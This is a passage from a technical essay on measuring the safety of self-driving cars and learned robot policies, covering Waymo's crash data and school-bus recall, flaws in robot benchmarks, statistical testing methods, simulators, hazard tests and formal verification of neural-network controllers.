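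In tests of collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober and already watching the danger. This standard is stricter than the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues argue that crashing less often than human drivers does not by itself make a self-driving car safe.

*Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) presents crash data as one stage in this cycle and reports a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes. Later results have been at least as good, which gives some support to the release process as well as to the cars. Outsiders can check the crash counts against public reports, but they have to rely much more on Waymo for the hazard analysis and simulations.

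### New software and new cities

Most of Waymo's results combine miles from every software version since driverless service began. Waymo says that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. The combined results show whether the service has been safer than human driving, but they are weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

Waymo's fleet is large enough to provide some evidence about an update quickly. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. At its average rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes a month, so an update that doubled the rate would probably stand out. Serious injuries are too rare for this. A month without any would put the upper bound on their rate at about 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human benchmark of 0.21.

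Waymo's crash figures for Atlanta and Austin, two newer cities, also cover too few miles to show much about its safety there. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and about 15% of the time they would have had none. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in roughly half a million miles.

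Even a long driving record may leave out conditions that cars encounter in a new city. Waymo notes that its data include no appreciable snowfall. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the company suspended service in Atlanta because its taxis could not handle floods there. Suspending service limits driving to conditions with better evidence, but it leaves passengers without a taxi.

The record also comes from a single company, Waymo, which according to Teoh and colleagues is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for researchers to calculate a comparable rate. Developers such as Wayve and Tesla rely more on end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images into driving decisions. Their systems are closer to a learned robot policy than Waymo's, but Waymo's results can't be used to show how safe those systems are.

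### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses after stopping for them, while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August left that feature unchanged but altered how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting behind a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on.

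Waymo's engineers could trace the fault to a named feature and a specific change, whereas with an end-to-end network they might have found only that the behaviour began after retraining.

The company noticed the first case on 22 September, decided on a fix on 30 October and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But the Austin school district, in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), described a Waymo passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

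None of this would have been visible in the crash rate. Waymo was then driving about 14 million miles a month, judging by the milestones in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). At its average rate, Waymo would have had about 19 injury crashes in the two months that the faulty software was in wide use, and hitting a child would have raised the count to about 20.

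Waymo said a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but a school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

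Months without citations are hard to interpret because police or a camera must catch each offence, and schools close for the summer. A better measure would be the number of stopped school buses the cars had met and the number they had passed illegally. A thousand recorded encounters without a violation would support a claim of fewer than about 3 violations per thousand encounters, but even millions of miles on streets without school buses would not strengthen that claim.

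### Why a good average doesn't excuse a known defect

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles and not by a viral video or an isolated incident. Smart Cities Dive quotes him in its coverage of the IIHS study. He has a point, because a single crash can have an outsized effect even though it can't provide a reliable estimate of how often such crashes happen. Uber's self-driving programme closed after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's closed after a car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path in 2023.

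The school-bus incidents are evidence about the design of Waymo's software, even if they are useless for estimating the overall crash rate. When a Waymo drives past a stopped school bus because of its software, thousands of other cars running that software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas one person's mistake reveals little about other drivers.

A comparison with human drivers is also the wrong test for a defect that engineers know how to fix, though it helps a city decide whether to allow the taxis at all. Once a taxi is on the road, it should be compared with the same taxi after the repair. If the repair is cheap and removes a danger to children, engineers should make it even if the taxi has fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers do. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

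Not every defect should take the whole fleet off the road, because some passengers would then travel in human-driven cars, which crash more often. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating only while students were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to the company, Topka (2025) asked whether it would do so. A restriction like this removes most of the danger while engineers check the repair and leaves the service running for the rest of the day.

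### What carries over to other robots

The maker of the warehouse robot could copy much of Waymo's method. It could publish hours of operation along with injuries, report results separately for each site and software version, and use near misses to find faults before anyone is hurt. The statistical methods would be the same, but the maker would have much less data.

Waymo's record amounts to about 18 million hours of driving at an average of 15 miles per hour. The warehouse fleet of 100 robots would need more than 22 years to match it. Waymo also owns its cars, can update them all within weeks and can review sensor recordings after an incident. A maker that sells robots to hundreds of customers may not learn that one has hit somebody.

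There is no obvious human baseline for the robot either. For driving, police have recorded crashes for decades, and governments estimate how far people drive. Employers record workplace injuries, but usually not how many crates each person moved or how often someone dropped one. A robot also changes who gets hurt, because a worker who carries crates may strain her own back, while a robot doing the same job may run into someone else. Forklift trucks might be a fairer comparison for collisions, but not for a falling crate or an arm that traps a hand.

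Crash reporting is compulsory for cars and the reports are public, so Teoh and Jang could check a company's claims. Without similar reports from warehouses, a low injury count might only mean that few people reported injuries.

Driving conditions vary, but every mile belongs to roughly the same task. A robot with a vision-language-action model may do tasks as different as carrying crates, unloading a lorry and cleaning up broken glass. If a fleet split 3 million injury-free hours equally among 100 tasks, each task would have only 30,000 hours of evidence, enough to support a claim of at most one injury per 10,000 hours.

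## How robot policies are tested today

Most learned robot policies have no record of use in a deployed fleet, so nearly all the evidence about them comes from laboratory trials and simulation. Real trials are slow, partly because someone has to reset the scene each time. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often run only 10 to 60 of them. With so few trials, careless testing can easily create an apparent difference between two policies that is larger than the real difference being measured.

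### A sound test on a real robot

Testers need to define success before the robot moves. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three of them watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot poured the ice, hesitated, then put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of them called this a failure and the third called it a success. A better criterion would require all the ice to end up in the sink and the cup to be standing on the table. The researchers recommend that the designer of the behaviour write the criterion and that someone else apply it, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording.

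The starting scenes should also match. Testers can mark positions on the table, or overlay an image of the earlier scene on the live camera feed and move the objects until the two match. When comparing two policies, testers should alternate between them within one session so that the lighting is the same for both. The evaluator should not know which policy is running. The people who recorded the demonstrations should not do the evaluation, because they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

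A success rate alone leaves out most of what an evaluator sees, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues score each stage of a task. One pancake-flipping policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It usually failed when lifting the pancake onto the plate.

Software can score some behaviour automatically by checking sensor recordings against a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. For a robot that pushes a bowl across a table, one rule was

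$$\Box\,(\text{contact} > 100 \rightarrow z > 0.25)$$

The box means "at all times" and $z$ is the height of the end of the arm. The rule requires the end of the arm to be above a set height whenever the arm is touching something, which keeps it off the table. The software also calculates how close each run came to breaking the rule. With a similar rule about distance from people, the maker of the warehouse robot could check every delivery for near misses.

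Finally, testers should report the number of trials and the uncertainty. The two shirt-folding policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of 25 trials each, too few to tell which is better. If those were the true rates, a conventional test at the 5% level would need about 440 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What published scores leave out

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered robot hands. Only 70 state how many trials a reported success rate is based on. Ninety-eight define success, but no two use the same criterion. In one paper, the hand has to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds; in another, half a second in simulation is enough. These counts are lower bounds, because Abuelsamen may have missed details that some papers give.

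The survey also explains why these scores matter so much. Classical grasp theory can prove whether a given set of contacts will hold an object still and calculate how hard each finger has to press, but it doesn't determine what the fingers should do next. Learned policies do, but their developers rely on a score from many simulated attempts instead of a proof.

Many scores for vision-language-action models come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which 79 papers reported results in March 2026. An audit of five simulated benchmarks that year found that a network with only 90 million parameters and no language-processing component scored at or near the best published results on LIBERO. A high LIBERO score is therefore poor evidence that a policy understands its instructions. The audit also found that most reported improvements were not provably statistically significant.

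A high success rate may also be poor evidence that the policy can find the object. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) examined ten LIBERO tasks in which the robot has to pick up a named object. In six of them, the object is in the same place in all 50 standard starting scenes, within 0.7 millimetres of its position in the training demonstrations. They moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the placements where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time, as evidence that the task was still possible.

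| Policy | Success in standard scenes | Success with the object moved |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned on altered LIBERO tasks | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| $\pi_0$ | 87.3% | 12.9% |

All of these policies carried out ten actions before taking a new observation, a setting that also affects the score. By default, $\pi_{0.5}$ carries out 50 actions at a time. With that setting and the same parameters, it succeeded in 85.7% of the standard scenes and only 40.2% of the altered ones.

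Ide and colleagues also found a fault in LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 altered LIBERO tasks for measuring robustness. In 8,493 of them, the software adds camera settings and other parameters to the end of the instruction, so a robot might be told to pick up the soup and then given a string of numbers. Removing this text raised the fine-tuned SmolVLA's success on the object tasks from 7.3% to 59.0%, but eight of the ten policies tested changed by at most 8.2 percentage points.

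Ide and colleagues' most worrying result for a safety case came from fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ on one task. Its success rate in the standard scenes stayed at 100%, but its success rate with the object moved fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. The warehouse robot's maker could miss a loss like this if it retrained the policy and repeated only the old test.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), policies that had scored above 90% fell to almost zero under changes such as new object positions and reworded instructions. But the policy in *HINT-WAM* (2026) succeeded in 80.94% of 1,800 random placements and 78.88% of trials with the fixed test placements, so it had evidently not memorised the fixed ones. Those random placements may have stayed within the benchmark's usual range, whereas Ide and colleagues deliberately went outside it. A policy can learn to find an object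 anywhere within the area its demonstrations covered and still fail just outside it.

### Stopping a comparison early

Several hundred trials per policy is more than most laboratories can run. Stopping as soon as the difference looks significant saves trials but raises the error rate, as extending an acceptance test does. Sequential tests are designed to allow early stopping while controlling the error rate.

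Snyder and colleagues developed one called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets that the new policy is better than the old one. The tester's stake begins at $X_0 = 1$. After each pair of trials, one per policy, it becomes

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr)$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old policies' scores, between 0 and 1, and $\xi_n$ is the fraction of the stake that the tester risks. She must choose this fraction before seeing the result. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, whichever fractions she chooses. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the stake after every pair and stop when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better.

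Suppose she always risks half her stake. The stake grows by half whenever only the new policy succeeds and halves whenever only the old one succeeds. She could stop after eight wins without a loss. If she risked everything each time, she could stop after five straight wins, but a single loss would permanently reduce her stake to zero. N-SCORE adjusts the fraction risked based on earlier results.

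Snyder and colleagues applied the method to recorded trials comparing robots trained on many tasks with robots trained on one. They also applied STEP, a sequential test from 2025 that uses only whether each trial succeeded or failed.

| Trials needed | Fixed number | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five tasks on real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

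STEP reduced the number of simulated trials by 36% and real trials by 25%. N-SCORE's larger savings come from giving credit for completed stages of a task, since it needed slightly more trials than STEP when both counted only full success. Partial credit distinguished the policies in four of the five real tasks, compared with two for full success alone. But partial credit measures something slightly different, because a policy that gets further through a task on average may not finish it more often.

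The error limit assumes that trials are independent and conditions don't change, so a sequential test doesn't correct for a scene that changes during the afternoon. It saves the most trials when one policy is clearly better.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but simulators model friction, lighting and contact imprecisely. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of real trials to estimate and remove the simulator's average error. Its method, SureSim, adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few careful measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

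The testers draw $n + N$ scenes at random from the conditions they care about and simulate the policy in all of them. They then choose $n$ of those scenes at random and run the real robot there as well. If $f_i$ is the simulated score in scene $i$ and $Y_i$ is the real one, the estimate of the real average is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

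Suppose the warehouse robot succeeds in 92% of 1,000 simulated deliveries. The maker repeats 60 of them with the real robot, which succeeds in 47. The simulated robot succeeded in 53 of the same 60, so the simulator overstated the success rate by 10 percentage points. Subtracting this from 92% gives a corrected estimate of 82%.

The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator makes the confidence interval wider. With enough simulated trials, almost all the uncertainty comes from the differences $Y_i - f_i$. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of those differences is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. Below that, the maker would get a more precise estimate from the real trials alone.

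Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph for simulation. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. For this policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Testing 60 objects both ways and another 700 only in simulation narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by just over a quarter. For the other policy, $\pi_0$, which they tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth.

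Without the hardest of the four positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and SureSim saved no real trials. The simulator had correctly shown that one position was harder than the others, but it could not predict which objects would be difficult in the easier positions.

The mathematical guarantee also requires all the scenes to come from the same distribution. These experiments satisfied this requirement only approximately, because the additional simulated objects came from a different collection. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a large library of real objects with matching 3D models.

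The correction is also weak for rare failures. Even if the simulator correctly predicted whether an injury occurred in all 60 paired trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. Running millions more simulations would not lower that bound, because only paired trials measure the simulator's errors.

### Simulators that generate video

Building a conventional simulation of a new room takes a lot of work. A learned video simulator, often called a world model, needs only a starting image and a sequence of robot actions to generate a video of what would happen next.

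These models usually learn from recordings of successful demonstrations, so they tend to show the robot succeeding even when its actions should lead to failure. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with their model, HF-WM. They altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper open too early. They had no real videos of the resulting failures, so they used other AI models to judge whether the robot in the generated video followed the altered actions and whether the objects moved plausibly.

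The extra training seems to have helped. Tu and colleagues compared the motion in generated videos with the actions the models had received, using 100 recordings from a standard collection of demonstrations and 100 real failures. HF-WM's error was 0.328 on the demonstrations and 0.336 on the failures, compared with 0.445 and 0.712 for the next-best model.

They then used HF-WM to evaluate six policies from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test policies on the same type of robot. For each policy, they gave HF-WM the first image and the policy's actions from each of 90 sessions, and had the AI model GPT-5 judge from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded. The estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, and the policies' ranking was almost the same.

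This is a strong result for ranking policies, but with six points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998 by a standard approximation. Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors, so a simulator that overestimated every policy by 20 percentage points could still have a correlation of 1.

HF-WM also received the policies' action sequences in advance, so the policies didn't have to respond to the generated images. To evaluate a new policy without a real robot, a tester would have to let it choose each action based on the generated video. A small error in one image could then lead to a wrong action, which would change the images and actions that followed.

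### Why average agreement can miss rare harm

If each of the six policies injured someone in one of every 1,000 sessions on average, there would be about a 58% chance of seeing no injury in the 540 sessions. If one injury did occur and the video model showed a harmless near miss instead, that policy's estimated success rate would change by at most about one percentage point, and the correlation would barely change. If the robot completed its task despite the injury, the correlation wouldn't change at all.

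Two sets of trials can also have the same failure rate while the failures occur in different scenes. A warehouse robot might fail in 5% of simulated deliveries because crates slip, and in 5% of real ones because it misjudges distances under a flickering lamp. An engineer who studied only the simulated failures would fix the grip but not the distance errors, which endanger staff.

Harmful contact is particularly hard to simulate. Whether it injures someone depends partly on where the arm strikes, how fast it is moving and whether the person can step back. Demonstrations contain almost no examples of harmful contact. Before trusting a simulator to predict injuries, a maker would need to compare its results with measurements from real impacts, perhaps on dummies fitted with force sensors.

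### Searching for failures

Testers can look for situations that make a robot fail instead of sampling ordinary ones. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) did this for a simulated pick-and-place task in two stages. The first stage ran 10,000 trials with each of two robot arms, spread evenly over the possible conditions. For one arm, the conditions were friction, mass, size, shape, balance, position, the number of obstacles and the error in the joints. The second stage ran 10,000 more trials with that arm, concentrating on ranges where it had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time.

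Kim used the results to draw a boundary at which the arm has an even chance of success. For an object of mass $m$ kilograms, the required friction is

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

This formula gives about 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram one, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object. An operator can turn a formula like this into a rule about which objects the robot may handle. Better grip raised the success rate and also changed how the arm failed. It mostly ran out of time with slippery objects and mostly hit obstacles when friction was high.

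It is less clear that the second stage was worth the effort. A model trained on the first 10,000 trials with that arm ranked a random failure as riskier than a random success 75.4% of the time, and adding the second stage raised this to 78.0%. Kim didn't compare the second stage with another 10,000 evenly spread trials, which might have helped as much.

The search was also designed to find conditions in which the robot fails about half the time. For a safety case, rare failures in conditions that look safe matter more, and this method would direct trials away from those conditions.

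The controller in these experiments was scripted rather than learned. A search for a learned policy's failures would also have to vary what appears in the camera image, such as a reflection or a logo on a crate.

Kim tested seven vision-language-action models in 68 simulated industrial scenes, and all seven failed in every scene. One was a version of GR00T N1.6 that had succeeded in 97.65% of trials on part of LIBERO. Kim, who works for a company, concludes that policies need a separate validation step before deployment. That seems sensible, but the failures are hard to interpret. The models failed even in ordinary scenes, the simulator looked different from their training data, and Kim suspects that one model's actions were scaled incorrectly. A scripted controller passed in all 68 scenes, which shows that the tasks were possible but not that the camera images suited the learned policies.

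### Testing whether a policy recognises danger

A robot can also cause harm by doing exactly what someone asked. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of tasks that require almost the same movements. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a hot stove. In another, it inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. If a policy can do the safe task but doesn't do the dangerous one, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

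The full collection has 51 scenarios covering seven kinds of hazard, including fire, chemicals and injury. Chen and colleagues trained four policies on safe tasks only and tested them on ten pairs. As the policies improved at the safe tasks during training, they also improved at the dangerous ones. By the end, $\pi_0$ completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones.

Even these figures understate the danger, because a clumsy robot may try to do something harmful but drop the object. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded three stages: the arm comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, it reaches a position from which harm is imminent, and it completes the action. For $\pi_0$, 61% of the dangerous trials reached the second stage. In the power-socket task, a policy called NORA would look slightly safer than VLA-Adapter if only completed actions were counted (34% against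 36%), but it reached the second stage far more often (62% against 46%).

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on a real arm, using harmless substitutes such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby. Across five kinds of task, with 100 trials of each dangerous instruction, $\pi_0$ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. It handed the mannequin a safe object in 89% of trials and a dangerous one in 82%.

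They then added training examples in which the robot starts to move and returns to a safe position when the instruction is dangerous. The rate for dangerous tasks fell to 0.4% (2 of 500 trials), and the rate for safe tasks was 47.4%. This is a large improvement with no apparent loss of performance on safe tasks. But the training examples covered the same kinds of danger as the test, so the result doesn't show that the robot would recognise a new kind. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked or sounded alike.

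HazardArena also leaves out instructions that are dangerous only in some scenes, a hazard that matters in a warehouse. Its tasks use instructions that are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone on a stove, whereas the instruction to fetch the blue crate is dangerous only when someone is under the shelf. The maker could test for this hazard by giving the crate instruction in two matched scenes, one with a dummy under the shelf and one without, and recording how close the robot comes to the dummy.

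### Success, robustness and harm

Gao and colleagues distinguish robustness, which means maintaining task performance when conditions change, from safety, which means keeping risks within stated limits. Both differ from the success rate that most papers report.

Testers measure robustness by comparing a policy's success rate in one mix of situations, $D$, with its rate in a different mix, $D'$. The result depends on both mixes, so robustness has no single value, and testers have to name each change and report its result separately.

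The rate of harm needs a count of its own. If the robot makes $k$ deliveries an hour, and $h(s)$ is the expected number of injuries in a delivery that starts from situation $s$, the hourly injury rate is

$$\lambda = k\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}[h(s)]$$

This formula does not include the success rate, and a single score that combines the two hides the difference between them. The fine-tuned GR00T N1.6 scored 49 out of 100 overall on ROBOGATE, and the scripted controller scored 76. GR00T got its points for moving quickly and avoiding collisions, although it never picked anything up.

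Suppose the warehouse robot makes 30 deliveries an hour and succeeds in 98% of them. In a million hours it would fail 600,000 times. To stay within one injury per million hours, at most one of those failures could injure someone, even if every successful delivery were harmless. If one failure in 1,000 caused an injury, 600 injuries would result. Raising the success rate to 99% would still leave 300 injuries if failures stayed as dangerous as before, even though the improvement would look excellent on a benchmark.

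## What can be proved about a neural network controller

Trials only sample the situations a robot might meet. A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA, writes the general form of such a guarantee as

$$\forall x \in D:\quad y = f(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(x, y)$$

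Here $f$ is the network, $D$ is a set of inputs and $\varphi$ is the property that the network's output must have for every input in $D$. For example, $D$ might contain every scanner reading with an obstacle less than half a metre ahead, and $\varphi$ might be that the network doesn't command the wheels to go forward.

This is a statement about the network alone. A proof about the robot also needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings move:

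$$\dot{x} = F(x, \pi(x), w),\;\; x(0) \in X_0,\;\; w(t) \in W \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \notin U \;\text{ for } 0 \le t \le T$$

Now $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $\pi$ is the controller, $F$ is the model of motion, and $w$ is a disturbance such as a bump in the floor. The system must stay out of the unsafe states $U$ until time $T$, from every starting state in $X_0$ and under every disturbance in $W$. If $F$ is wrong, the robot may still hit someone even if the proof contains no mistake.

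### A small proof

Suppose a tiny network controls the warehouse robot's brakes. Its inputs are the distance $d$ to a person, in metres, and the robot's speed $v$, in metres per second. Its output is the braking command $c$, in metres per second squared:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(v - 0.2d) + \text{ReLU}(d - 2v)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The maker wants to prove that $c$ is at least 0.25 whenever $d$ is between 1.0 and 1.2 and $v$ is between 0.4 and 0.5.

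Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, calculates the lowest value of each term separately. The first term is lowest at $v = 0.4$ and $d = 1.2$, where it is 0.16. The second is lowest at $v = 0.5$ and $d = 1.0$, where it is 0. This gives a lower bound of 0.16 on the sum, which is too low to prove the property.

The true minimum is 0.30. The method underestimates it because it uses a distance of 1.2 metres in one term and 1.0 metres in the other, although the robot can only be at one distance at a time. Splitting the region into smaller boxes reduces this error. With four equal boxes, the bound rises to 0.23, which is still too low. With 16, the lowest bound is in the box with $d$ between 1.0 and 1.05 and $v$ between 0.475 and 0.5. There the first term is at least $0.475 - 0.2 \times 1.05 = 0.265$ and the second is at least 0. The other 15 boxes have higher bounds, so the property holds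 for every input in the region.

A better method keeps $d$ and $v$ in the formula for longer. Neither term is negative in this region, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and $c = 0.8d - v$. The minimum of $c$ is exactly 0.30, at $d = 1.0$ and $v = 0.5$, and the method finds it without any splitting. In a larger network, some ReLUs may be positive for some inputs and zero for others. The leading verification programs enclose each of these ReLUs between straight lines, calculate a bound, and split the problem if the bound is too loose.

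### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The best-known test for these programs is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The version researchers verify consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Every network has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. ACAS Xu suits formal proof because, as Goodloe points out, engineers already know how to build collision-avoidance systems by conventional means, so they can say precisely what such a system should do.

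Ten properties, some of them checked on all 45 networks, make up 186 problems. Early attempts took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs have now solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 problems and refuted it in 47 by finding an input for which the network breaks it. A refutation gives engineers a specific case to study, but it doesn't necessarily mean that two aircraft would collide, since each property concerns only the network's advice at one moment.

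The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, of which the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The results for α,β-CROWN show the range of networks:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone moves towards stable flight | 68 | 12 | 0 |
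| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice fits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | Steering stays close to a simpler formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | A tiny camera movement doesn't change the label | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

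A network with 138 million parameters is about half the size of the main network in a small vision-language-action model, but the properties checked for the large networks in the table are much weaker than those needed to prove that a robot running such a model is safe. In the indoor recognition problems, for example, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a warehouse robot's camera moves whenever the wheels turn.

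VLAs also use transformers, which are harder to verify than most networks in the table. One set of 200 problems about small pixel changes uses two transformer image classifiers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the problems, while a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200. ACT's result needs checking, because it gave incorrect answers on other problems and this set excludes most cases with known counterexamples, which makes false proofs harder to detect.

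Special training can make networks easier to verify, but Ladner and colleagues describe its drawbacks. One specially trained network classified 57% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could certify the right answer for only 35% of the photographs when every pixel could change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

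Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The organisers judged 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner to be incorrect or to lack a valid counterexample. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds its results, and different chips or software may round differently. If a proof leaves only a tiny margin, the network may therefore break the property when it runs on the robot. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

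### From the network to the moving robot

The small braking proof covers only distances from 1.0 to 1.2 metres. At a distance of 0.5 metres and a speed of 0.25 metres per second, the same network outputs a braking command of only 0.15. The proof doesn't model how the robot moves, so it can't show whether the robot ever reaches that state.

Reachability analysis answers this by calculating every state the robot could be in after each step. Suppose the network updates its command every 0.1 seconds, the person stands still and the brakes do exactly what the network commands. In the original region, the command is between 0.30 and 0.56. After one step, the speed is between 0.344 and 0.47, and the distance is between about 0.95 and 1.17. Some of these distances are outside the original region, so the verifier must analyse the network again for the new region, and repeat this until the robot stops.

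The calculated regions usually include some states that the robot can't reach, and this excess can grow with every step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four programs on 12 problems of this kind. One of the programs, CORA, failed to verify a spacecraft-docking controller because the excess grew until the calculated region was useless, although the simulated flights looked stable.

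CORA did better on several other problems. It proved in about three seconds that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts braking. It also proved that a controller brings a simulated drone with 12 state variables to the right height and keeps it there. These controllers are small. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons.

Training can also make this kind of proof much easier. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller that steers a robot round an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training allowed for uncertainty about the robot's state.

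VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that gives advice on climbing and descending, shows how much depends on the model of the world. In this problem, an aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. The pilot can follow the same advice with different accelerations. Sasaki and colleagues report CORA's results for four starting speeds:

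| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot uses the middle acceleration | Pilot uses the worst allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

At 22.5 feet per second, the networks are the same in both columns and only the assumption about the pilot differs. To interpret a statement that the system passed verification, a reader would need to know what the proof assumed about the pilot.

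### Why the method does not reach a whole robot policy

Nobody can write down what a person looks like in pixels. Similarly, Goodloe points out that gigabytes of pictures don't amount to a specification of a hummingbird. Without a specification, there is no property $\varphi$ to prove. Proving the wrong property would be of little help, since aircraft accidents have come more from wrong requirements than from failed verification.

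Researchers often prove local robustness instead, which they can define exactly. A network $N$ is robust around an image $x_0$ if

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x_0)$$

The formula means that no input change smaller than $\delta$ alters the network's answer, but it doesn't require that answer to be right. If the warehouse robot's network mistakes a crouching worker for a sack, a robustness proof may only show that the network makes the same mistake for every image that differs by less than $\delta$.

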